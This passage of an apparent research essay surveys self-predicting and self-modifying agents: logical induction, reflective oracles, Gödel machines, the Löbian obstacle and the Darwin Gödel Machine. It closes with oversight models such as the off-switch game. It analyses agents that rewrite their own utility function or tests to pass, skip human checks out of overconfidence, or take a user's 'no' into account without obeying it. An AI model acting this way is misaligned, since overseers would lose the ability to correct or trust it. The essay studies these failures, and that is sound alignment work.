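An agent that plans its own computation needs to forecast some of its later decisions, because a computation is valuable only if it might change one of them. In the share-price example, the agent gave the second piece of evidence a two-thirds chance of agreeing with the first, so it could forecast what it would later predict. Such a forecast is compatible with a ban like Spohn's, because the later prediction is not one of the acts the agent is choosing among when it decides whether to get more evidence. A forecast of total token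 use is different, because it also covers the choice the agent is making now.

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, an informal essay about language models, goes to the opposite extreme and treats actions as a kind of prediction. It defines an action, roughly, as a belief that is more likely to be true if the agent holds it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action because the agent grabs the glass whenever it believes it will. Such forecasts don't defeat themselves, but more than one can be self-fulfilling. "I take the $5" and "I take the $10" would both come true if the agent believed them, so accuracy alone gives it no reason to prefer the $10. The essay doesn't give a full mathematical model but suggests logical induction as a starting point for one.

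### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. A slow theorem-prover gradually settles which statements are true, while simple programs called traders buy and sell shares. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

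This condition has many consequences. If the algorithm kept pricing statements of the form "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 15 cents when only a tenth of them are true, a trader could sell a share in each for an average profit of 5 cents. The algorithm must therefore learn to price them at about 10 cents, unless it can find a pattern in the digits. Prices must also settle down. If a price moved back and forth between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

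The algorithm handles self-reference in the same way. One example is a statement that its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders can profit by buying if the price is clearly below 50 cents, because the statement is then true, and by selling if the price is clearly above 50 cents, because it is then false. Over a series of such statements, one for each day, the price approaches 50 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, explains that an abrupt reversal like the one in the diagonal argument can't occur because traders' orders have to change continuously with prices.

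A logical inductor learns to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs and to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones, so it expects to benefit from more thinking. But it doesn't learn whether another hour of thinking is worthwhile. Garrabrant and colleagues state that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and does not "think about what to think about". Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory provides no useful estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

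Logical induction deals with self-reference in an agent's beliefs but doesn't resolve the deliberation-cost regress. It doesn't fully solve the five-and-ten problem either. If the agent never takes the $10, shares that depend on its taking the $10 never pay out, so traders can't correct a bad price. Oesterheld and colleagues note that random actions would fix this, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require them.

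### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers certain questions in a single step, however much computation they would otherwise take. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers an oracle for questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" M can be any program that is sure to finish with an output of 0 or 1, including one that consults the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

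This exception resolves the diagonal argument. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own chance of outputting 1 is greater than 50%, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 50%, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle can answer all such queries consistently.

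An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions with one question. Let u₀ and u₁ be their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent sets up a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2

and asks whether this is greater than 1/2. If the $5 has a utility of 0.5 and the $10 has a utility of 1, the probability is 0.75, so the agent takes the $10. It avoids the five-and-ten problem because its model specifies what each action would bring, whether or not the agent takes it. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent has such a model and don't explain how it could get one.

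Their result also covers agents that predict each other. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If two ordinary programs tried to predict each other by simulation, each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would ever finish. With a reflective oracle, both players choose heads half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

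No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ordinary program can approximate one in a weak sense. The approximations eventually reach any desired accuracy, but the program can't compute how accurate they are at any given time. An agent using this program would have to decide how long to run it, which again raises the question of how long to think. Reflective oracles thus remove the self-reference but assume away the computation required. Like Lipman's fixed point, they show that a consistent description exists without showing how an agent with limited computation could use it.

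### Universal agents that predict themselves

Researchers have used these oracles to revise AIXI, Marcus Hutter's 2000 mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to simpler programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It is an extreme version of Alexei. No computer can run AIXI, so it never considers an environment that contains an agent like itself.

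The most direct repair is to have AIXI predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the result joint AIXI and show that it can fail in a very simple environment, where each reward repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this pattern. Rescaling its predictions so that the probabilities add up to one lets it learn any deterministic environment. Even without this change, the failure may never occur in practice, because Wyeth and Hutter assume an adversary picks the actions, and joint AIXI might not choose such a sequence itself.

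They think more highly of reflective AIXI, which can consider environments containing agents like itself because it has access to a reflective oracle. But they point out that it still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would approach improving itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that considers whole universes containing its own program, and predicts its actions and observations together. It consults an oracle whose predictions are already consistent with one another (a fixed point), so it never has to work through "I predict that you predict that I predict". It also learns about similar agents by learning about itself. If it plays a game against an exact copy, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates where the standard game-theoretic choice is to betray the other player.

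This again requires unlimited computation. The agent has to consider universes that no computer could simulate, and all the agents must share the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues observe that further explicit reasoning would be redundant for their ideal agent, because its predictions already take everything into account. Such an agent never has to decide whether more thinking is worthwhile. A real language model also predicts itself without endless recursion, because it doesn't simulate itself, but its predictions are imperfect. More reasoning may improve them, so the time and computation that reasoning takes matter again.

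A form of the five-and-ten problem also remains. The agent treats its own actions as evidence about which universe it is in, so it can believe that departing from its usual behaviour would indicate a bad universe. For example, an agent that always takes the $5 might believe that it would take the $10 only in a universe where $10 bills are worthless. Because it never takes the $10, it never tests this belief. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy in any deterministic environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy look best. More exploration could correct such beliefs, but random exploration can be dangerous, and the researchers consider safe exploration an open problem.

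### Testing promises against results

Oesterheld and colleagues do without a complete self-model. Their agent makes a long series of decisions and learns from the rewards, which range from 0 to 1. It has a collection of hypotheses, which are simple programs that recommend an option in each decision and promise a certain reward. The agent also estimates its own reward each time. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

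- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendations, and the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of what the hypothesis promised.

An auction can produce such an agent. For each decision, hypotheses bid by promising a reward, and the agent follows the highest bidder. The winner pays what it promised and receives the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than its wealth. If one starts with 2 units and keeps promising 0.9 but delivering 0.5, it loses 0.4 with each win. After three wins it has 0.8 left and can no longer promise 0.9. But every hypothesis receives a small allowance from time to time, so none is shut out forever.

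This method solves the five-and-ten problem without reasoning about actions the agent won't take. Suppose the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. The hypothesis "take the $10 and expect 1" is correct in every test, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. The agent must therefore raise its own estimate to 1, and to avoid overestimating, it has to take the $10 nearly every time. By similar reasoning, it learns to take the 50 cents in the Simplified Adversarial Offer.

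It also answers Savage's question about remote digits of pi. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a fixed payment and a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of pi is 1. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, it learns to take the bet when the payment is below 0.5 and the payment when it is above 0.5, without having to compute the digit.

Such an agent needs only slightly more computation than its hypotheses. If they may use about t² steps in decision number t, for example, the agent needs t² steps multiplied by a factor that must grow with t, but can grow as slowly as one likes. If the hypotheses could use as much computation as the agent, one of them could run the agent's own program, always recommend an option the agent doesn't choose, and promise the highest possible reward. The agent would have to test this hypothesis by following its recommendations, but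 it never would. The diagonal argument therefore applies here too, so an agent of this kind can judge only hypotheses that use less computation than it does.

The theory's guarantees hold only in the long run, so an agent could take the $5 a million times and still satisfy them. The theory also considers only the immediate reward of each decision. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could tell an agent how best to use, for example, ten hours of computing time on any given problem. They contrast their approach with Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, which leaves the designer to work out how the agent should use its limited computing time. Their own agents are easier to build but behave reasonably only in the limit.

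The theory removes the self-reference and can deal with part of the deliberation-cost regress. Suppose the agent can either answer now or run a longer program first, and the reward takes the delay into account. Over many decisions, the agent will learn whether the longer program is worth running, without having to calculate this in advance. But the rewards don't account for the resources used to run the auction. The designer also sets how much time the agent's hypotheses may use, and the agent never evaluates whether a different limit would be better.

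## What the regress means for agents that modify themselves

An agent that could rewrite its own code could change anything about how it decides, including the computing limits that Oesterheld and colleagues leave to the designer. Before each rewrite, it would need a reason to expect an improvement, and looking for that reason would use computing time it could have spent on its task. In most research, the reason is either a mathematical proof or test results.

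### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine's initial program contains a problem solver and a proof searcher. The problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, deals with the outside world. The proof searcher looks for useful rewrites. The program also contains axioms, the statements that the machine may assume in its proofs. They describe the hardware, the initial program, the designer's knowledge of the environment, and the machine's utility function. The utility function includes the cost of every computation, including the search for proofs.

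The machine rewrites itself as follows:

1. The proof searcher runs a small program that proposes new code and builds a proof from the axioms.
2. It checks whether the proof ends in a "target theorem", which states that switching to the new code at a particular moment will bring more utility than continuing with the present program.
3. It checks that this moment has not already passed.
4. If so, the machine switches. The new code may replace anything in the old program, including the proof searcher.

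If the machine keeps its present program, it also keeps searching for a better rewrite. Suppose it earns $1 an hour and finds new code that would earn $1.50 an hour but would delete the proof searcher. It can also prove that no rewrite would earn more than $2 an hour, and that finding another rewrite would take at least 100 hours.

| Time left | Rewrite now | Keep searching |
|---|---|---|
| 150 hours | $225 | At most $100 + $100 = $200 |
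| 1,000 hours | $1,500 | At most $100 + $1,800 = $1,900 |

The machine can prove that it should rewrite itself now if it has 150 hours left, but not if it has 1,000, so in that case it keeps searching. It only has to prove which option has the higher value and never needs the exact value of either. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the moment it takes to make the change.

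Schmidhuber proves that if the machine's axioms are consistent, every rewrite it makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making the rewrite is better than waiting for any alternative the searcher might find later. If waiting were better, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it.

### Does the machine merge all the levels?

Schmidhuber argues that a proof of the target theorem also shows that the rewrite is good for all the later rewrites it affects. In his view, this collapses all the higher levels into one. Each problem in Conlisk's sequence leaves out the cost of its own solution, but the target theorem includes the costs of acting, searching further and making any later rewrites. Once the machine has a proof, it therefore doesn't need to consider whether to think more before using it.

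The comparison covers only the future, however, so no proof justifies the time the machine spends before it finds its first one. The designer decides how to divide that time between the problem solver and the proof searcher, and in what order to try possible proofs. The machine can change these arrangements only after finding a proof under the original ones. A machine that never finds a proof also satisfies the optimality theorem, because it never rewrites itself. It runs its initial problem solver forever and wastes the time it spends searching for proofs.

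The search order can greatly affect how long it takes to find a proof. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof-generating program a share of the time in proportion to a probability that the designer assigned to it, and doubles the total time in each round. If the right program needs 1,000 steps and has a probability of 1 in 1,024, the searcher will find the proof within about two million steps. But if the programming language has ten equally likely instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, its probability is 1 in 10^20. At a billion steps per second, the search could then take three million years. Schmidhuber shows that the search has the best possible order of complexity, but that measure leaves out constant factors such as 10^20.

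The axioms limit the machine too. It has to ignore any change that it can't prove to be an improvement from those axioms within its limits of time and memory. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much about an unprovable improvement either. But people often adopt a new method because it worked when they tried it, without proof that it will work again.

He expects small rewrites to be the easiest to justify. In his example, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The machine has no time to find the best route, but it should be able to prove that it will go hungry unless it leaves now. It can then rewrite only the plan for the next half hour and leave the details for later.

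### Why an agent can't vouch for its successor

In the $1.50 example, the new code deletes the proof searcher. Keeping the searcher looks better, because with 1,000 hours left, the machine could earn $150 in the first 100 hours and then perhaps $2 an hour, for a total of $1,950. But to prove that keeping it is an improvement, the machine has to show that its successor won't later adopt a harmful rewrite. The successor will rely on its own proofs, so the machine has to show that those proofs can be trusted.

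Löb's theorem, which explained why an agent might take $5 instead of $10, makes this difficult. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule, also using proofs in T.

1. The successor will perform an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. To approve the successor without checking each of its actions, the agent has to prove in T that whenever T proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
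3. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about a particular action only if T already proves that the action is safe.
4. If T could prove it about every action, T would therefore prove that every action is safe, including switching off the power to a hospital. Its proofs of safety would be worthless.

The agent can still approve a successor if it works out in advance what the successor will do and proves that each action is safe. It could do this for a successor that only presses a lever. But checking every action in advance takes away much of the benefit of building a successor that can think faster or better.

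Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013, and researchers call it the Löbian obstacle. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, they showed that an agent can prove its successor's theory consistent only if that theory is weaker than its own. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds that the agent can't even affirm the soundness of its current reasoning. The difficulty therefore arises even if the agent leaves its logic unchanged.

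The Löbian obstacle is compatible with Schmidhuber's theorem. Schmidhuber assumes from outside the machine that its axioms are consistent, and proves from this that any rewrite it makes is optimal. The obstacle concerns which rewrites the machine itself can prove useful. The machine may be unable to justify exactly the rewrites that would let it keep improving.

### Ways round the obstacle

An agent could give each successor a weaker theory. The designer might start with a basic theory, form a stronger one by adding the assumption that the basic theory is sound, and repeat this step 100 times. An agent with the strongest theory can trust a successor with the next strongest, and so on. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and after 100 successors none of the added assumptions are left.

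*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests restricting what the successor may do. If the successor can prove theorems but not act, the first agent can judge each result as it arrives instead of approving all of them in advance. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean preventing it from changing part of its source code. The agent then gives up the freedom to rewrite all of its code, which was the point of the Gödel machine, and has to rely on the designer's choice of the fixed part.

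Another approach changes the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies three assumptions that lead to Löb's theorem when an agent can form sentences about its own knowledge:

- If the agent knows that p implies q, and knows p, then it knows q.
- If it knows something, it knows that it knows it.
- It knows everything that its logic proves.

These assumptions are common in economics, philosophy and computer science. The paper shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when self-referential sentences are added, and it offers two logics that avoid the problem. Any logic that avoids it must weaken at least one of the assumptions or limit what the agent can express about itself. Agents with little time to think may lose little if the third assumption is weakened, since it is a form of logical omniscience.

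Probabilistic reasoning offers another way out, because Löb's theorem does not hold for it, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) used this to study when an agent that maximizes expected utility does not want to change its own future choices. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned about its situation.

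An agent that chooses its responses to all situations at once gains nothing by rewriting itself, provided the environment rewards only outward behaviour and not how the agent arrived at it. The agent could simply have chosen the behaviour that the rewrite would produce. But no limited agent can plan a response to every situation in advance.

Demski and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that makes each choice when the situation arises. It knows the rule it will use later but not which action the rule will select. They prove that, under several strong assumptions, this agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself either. For example, each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation and can't trigger another modification. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing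 how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an undated set of research notes, finds that a slight error in this estimate does not grow through the proof. If the agent's estimate is at most 2 points too low, no modification will look more than 2 points better than leaving itself alone. For no modification to look better at all, the agent would have to learn to eliminate the error.

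These results show when an agent will keep its own rule, but not how it can find a better one. Their relevance to current AI is also uncertain. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objected in 2014 that recent successes in AI had come from statistical learning rather than logic. A language model that edits its own code does so without first proving that the edit is safe, so Löb's theorem won't stop it, but the edit could be unsafe.

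### Keeping the same goals

An agent that can perfectly predict the effects of rewriting itself may still make a harmful change if it values those effects in the wrong way. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways an agent can value its future.

Their example is a program that earns rewards for playing chess and finds a bug that lets it change its own utility function. It could set the function to 1, the highest possible value, whatever happens on the board. Suppose the program earns an average of 0.5 per move while it tries to win and 0.1 once it stops trying. Each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so continuing to play to win is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 and so on, or 5 in total.

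| Agent | How it values the future | Value of using the bug | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | With the utility function it will have at the time | 10 | Uses the bug |
| Ignorant | With its present utility function, assuming that it will go on acting as it does now | 5 | May use the bug, since it sees no difference |
| Realistic | With its present utility function, taking into account how the rewrite will change its actions | 1.4 | Plays on |

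The realistic agent values the bug at 1.4 because the agent would make one more good move, worth 0.5, before its play got worse. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function. Schmidhuber's machine is realistic in this sense, because it can change its utility function only if the change is better according to the old one.

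*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had shown that an agent will keep its utility function if it modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues' theorem holds without this restriction. A realistic agent may make modifications that bring no gain, such as replacing its code with an equally good version, but it won't make harmful ones.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the original goals are good or that the agent won't tamper with the chess program to make it report a win. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent may also remove useful features. If its designer has it try random actions to learn, and these lower its expected utility, it may rewrite itself to stop.

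Even an ideal agent of this kind can't choose from every possible policy. A policy specifies which action to take in each situation, and here each action includes a choice of the next policy. If the agent could choose any policy, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself, which is a contradiction. Lipman had to limit his computations to avoid a contradiction of the same kind. Some policies therefore have no name the agent can use to select them. Everitt and colleagues show that this does no harm, because the designer can ensure that an optimal policy has a name.

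A more serious limitation is that the agent has to be a perfect optimizer, with no deliberation costs.

### How a small error can become a large loss

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) drop the assumption that the agent optimizes perfectly. Their agent may choose a plan whose expected utility is up to a small amount ε below the best possible. Like the chess program, it discounts the future, so a reward t steps from now counts for γ^t times its full value, where γ is below 1.

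Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent earns 1 at every step if it does its job properly. Its total discounted reward is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Let ε be 0.1, so the agent's first choice is always within 1% of the best.

Now suppose that the agent can rewrite itself in a way that makes no difference for 44 steps but causes it to earn nothing from step 45 onwards. At step 45, this will cost everything the agent could still earn, which is 10. Seen from step 1, the loss is only

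0.9^44 × 10 = 0.097.

This is less than 0.1, so the agent may make the rewrite and still be within 1% of the best plan.

In general, if the agent was within ε of the best plan at the start, the most it can lose from step t onwards is

ε/γ^(t−1),

up to the total available, 1/(1 − γ).

| Step | Largest possible loss from then on, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.36 |
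| 41 | 6.77 |
| 45 | 10 |

An agent that can't rewrite itself and stays within 0.1 of the best plan at every step never loses more than 0.1 in this sense. Self-modification is dangerous because the agent decides at step 1 what it will do at step 45, when that step is still too distant to matter much to it. A more patient agent takes longer to go wrong. If γ is 0.99 and the error is still 1% of the total, the agent can't lose everything until step 460.

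By the agent's own standards, it never loses more than ε. The larger loss matters only to people who care about later steps more than the agent does. But Tětek and colleagues note that designers may discount the future because long-term planning takes too much computation. Designers who discount to reduce computation still care about what happens at step 45.

Other imperfections don't have this effect. If the agent optimizes perfectly but misjudges the utility of each step by up to 0.005, it loses at most 0.1 when γ is 0.9, and this limit is the same at step 45 as at step 1. It keeps choosing the best actions according to its nearly correct beliefs, and has no reason to adopt a policy it considers worse. Tětek and colleagues find the same pattern for agents with slightly wrong beliefs about their environment.

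These are worst cases. The agent in the example doesn't have to make the harmful rewrite, and might never come across it. The model also gives the agent an unlimited ability to modify itself and includes no one who could correct it. Still, knowing about its own imperfection would not necessarily help the agent, because, as Tětek and colleagues point out, its reasoning about the imperfection is subject to the same error. An agent that tried to work out how far to trust its judgment about rewrites would have to use that judgment.

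### Testing instead of proof

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most changes to an AI system cannot, in practice, be proved beneficial. For example, giving a coding agent another tool may confuse the underlying model, even though it sounds helpful. The system described in the paper instead makes the change and tests the result.

It starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. Each round then has three steps:

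1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours agents with high scores and few descendants, but every agent has some chance.
2. The chosen agent works from records of its own attempts at test problems. It receives a proposal for a new feature and adds the feature to its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming problems. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

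After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Only the code around the language model changed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the changes throughout.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions in which the original agent made all the changes, or in which the system always built on the latest agent instead of using the archive. Both did worse, so the improvement came partly from self-modification and partly from keeping agents that did not look best at the time.

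### What the evidence costs

Testing avoids the work of finding a proof but requires running trials. The SWE-bench set has 500 problems, so a full test of 80 new agents would take 40,000 attempts, or $40,000 at an illustrative $1 per attempt. Zhang and colleagues describe full tests as expensive. They first give each agent only 10 problems, then give more to agents that seem relatively strong.

Ten problems are enough to find out whether an agent works at all, but not to compare good agents. If an agent can solve half of all problems, its measured success rate will typically be off by about 16 percentage points after 10 attempts and about 2 points after 500. To halve the error, the system has to run four times as many tests.

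Picking the highest-scoring of many agents adds another error. Suppose 80 agents are equally good, with a true success rate of 50%, and each attempts a separate set of 100 problems. The best score will probably be about 62% through luck alone. The 30-point gain on SWE-bench is too large for such luck to explain, but a system that accepted every gain of a few points could spend many rounds on changes that had no effect.

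How much to test each rewrite is a question about how to decide how to decide. The Darwin Gödel Machine follows the staged rule that its designers chose, rather than calculating the answer itself. It therefore avoids the regress in the same way as an agent with a good default.

A test can also miss a problem that a proof would have to cover. The agent that stops earning at step 45 would get a perfect score in any test of 44 steps. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in a finite time, so it can't fully learn from experience whether the change was good.

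Higher scores do not by themselves establish safety, generality or improvement outside the tested range, as *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) cautions. There is some evidence of generality in this case, since Zhang and colleagues found that features the system discovered also helped with other models, benchmarks and tasks.

### Who sets the test and the search?

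The Darwin Gödel Machine can change how its agents write code, but it can't change how it chooses which agents to modify or how it maintains the archive. Its designers also chose the benchmarks. They assume that an agent with a better coding score will be better at improving itself, because self-improvement is also a coding task.

This assumption can fail, because a good programmer isn't necessarily good at deciding what to change. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a 2025 successor, therefore rates an agent by its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine combines the results of an agent's whole "clade", the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50% of problems and its descendants average 45%, while agent B solves 40% and its descendants average 55%. Agent A has the higher coding score, but B ranks higher when the whole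 clade is counted.

This resembles Russell and Wefald's treatment of computations, in which a computation may be valuable only because of the ones that follow it. The system's designers prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that knew the true value of each clade could simulate a Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate that value by creating and testing descendants, which takes more computation than testing the agent alone. The system uses Thompson sampling to choose which clade to expand. For each clade, it draws a success rate at random from the range that the results so far make plausible, then expands the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range, so it still has a chance of being chosen.

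Newer systems can edit other parts of the process. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that people also designed the step in which the Darwin Gödel Machine produces instructions for the next change, and that the system couldn't alter that step. A hyperagent combines the program that does the task and the program that modifies it into one, so it can edit how it proposes and makes improvements. It also isn't limited to coding, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says this approach has brought gains in several domains.

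Dream-RSI, another 2026 system, has almost the opposite design from the Darwin Gödel Machine. As *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes it, the system improves its exploration strategy by replaying the history of earlier discoveries, and leaves the underlying coding agent unchanged. Live-SWE-Agent, which appears in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), modifies its own tools while working on a software issue. It can fit the tools to the issue, but time spent on them delays the fix, and there are fewer uses over which to spread that time. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) is a further example of work on coding agents, and uses what its subtitle calls "comparative evolution".

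A hyperagent that changes how it improves itself still needs some way to tell whether the change helped. If it could also rewrite the test, it might choose one that is easy to pass, like the chess program that sets its utility to 1. Everitt and colleagues' result suggests that the agent should judge a new test by the old one, which makes the original test the final standard.

*A Relative-Computability Theory* also shows that self-modification doesn't by itself expand what an agent can compute in principle. If the language model, the files and the feedback from tests stay within fixed resources, one unchanging program can simulate the whole process, including every change to the improvement procedure. Self-modification can still make an agent much faster or more accurate. But the designer has to choose the simulating program's fixed starting point without the help of the improvements that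 follow.

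## What the regress means for oversight

A self-modifying agent relies on tests that its designers chose in advance. Later, people can also check an action before the agent takes it. If the agent decides when to ask for such a check, asking is one more step of deliberation that uses resources. The agent can plan for this step or skip it, and must judge beforehand whether it is worthwhile.

### What a check is worth

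Suppose an AI agent is about to run a command on a company's database. With probability 0.9 the command works and saves the company $10. Otherwise it damages records that cost $40 to restore. Running the command is worth

0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $40 = $5

on average. An engineer can tell in advance whether the command will work. With this check, the agent would run only the good commands and gain 0.9 × $10 = $9. The check therefore adds $4, and the agent should ask if the engineer's time costs less than that.

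Now suppose the agent wrongly puts the probability at 0.99. Running the command then seems to be worth $9.50 without the check and $9.90 with it, so the check seems to be worth only 40 cents. If the engineer's time costs $1, the agent won't ask. It will earn $5 per command on average, when it could have earned $8 by asking.

| Agent's estimate that the command will work | Best result without a check | Result with a free check | Apparent value of the check |
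|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $0 (do nothing) | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 0.5 | $0 (do nothing) | $5 | $5 |
| 0.9 | $5 | $9 | $4 |
| 0.99 | $9.50 | $9.90 | $0.40 |

The agent never asks because it is overconfident, so it also misses the evidence that would correct its estimate. If the engineer checked 20 commands, there would be a 61% chance that at least two were bad. That chance would be less than 2% if the agent's estimate of 0.99 were right, so two rejections would be a strong sign that the agent was overconfident.

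An agent that puts the probability at 0.5 will ask every time and see the engineer approve about 90% of its commands, so it can raise its estimate. Mild pessimism thus tends to correct itself, but extreme pessimism does not, because an agent with an estimate of 0.05 neither runs the command nor pays $1 to ask about it.

The overconfident agent may still learn from the damage it causes. If one command in ten is bad and the agent sees the repair bills, it should soon notice the problem. It is less likely to notice if the damage is rare, appears months later, or affects someone who doesn't report it.

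The agent could also ask for a few checks just to test its own estimates. If it has 1,000 similar commands ahead, spending $20 on 20 checks could earn up to $3 more on each of the others. Calculating the value of a check one command at a time leaves out this benefit. But an agent that is certain its estimate of 0.99 is correct expects to learn nothing from the test.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used the value of asking to study whether a machine would let people switch it off. In their model, a robot aims to maximize a human's utility but is uncertain how much utility, U, a possible action would bring. The robot can take the action at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, for a utility of 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

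They prove that if the human is rational, meaning that the human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, waiting is never worse than the robot's best alternative. If the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. Its advantage is the smaller of two amounts, the expected gain from good actions and the expected loss from bad ones:

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] Pr(U < 0)}.

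For the database command, these amounts are $9 and $4, so Δ is $4. For the overconfident agent, they are $9.90 and $0.40, so Δ is $0.40. The theorem still holds for the overconfident agent because asking is free in the model, so any positive advantage is enough. Once asking costs $1, the agent no longer prefers to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct", while an underconfident one will be ineffective.

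The theorem also assumes that the robot shares the human's aims, that the human chooses rationally, and that the game is played only once. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines the assumptions of a single round, a rational human and free feedback, and finds that minor changes to them can produce an agent that resists correction.

Human error has a large effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. Suppose the engineer gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the command is good or bad. Following the engineer's answer is then worth

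$9(1 − e) − $4e = $9 − $13e.

Even if asking the engineer uses no resources, asking and following the answer is better than running the command unchecked only if the engineer's error rate, e, is below about 31%. For the agent whose estimate is 0.99, e has to be below about 4%. Overconfidence thus makes the agent less willing to spend resources on advice and to follow it.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an assistant that may book a hotel for its user, Alice. The assistant thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the assistant hears her answer correctly. But if it confuses yes and no one time in 20, it should still expect the booking to be worth about 11 after hearing "no", because a good hotel would benefit Alice much more than a bad one would harm her.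 The assistant therefore has a reason to take her answer into account, but not to obey it.

Neth also argues that an agent may rationally refuse free information if it isn't certain that it will draw the right conclusions from it. Advanced agents have good reason to doubt this, because updating probabilities exactly is computationally intractable. An agent with a more accurate self-model can therefore end up asking for less information.

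Always asking can also be a mistake when the human is rational but lacks information. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an AI has some code for deleting files. It knows whether the code suits the old or the new version of the operating system, but only the human knows which version the computer runs, and they can't share what they know. The payoffs are:

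| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

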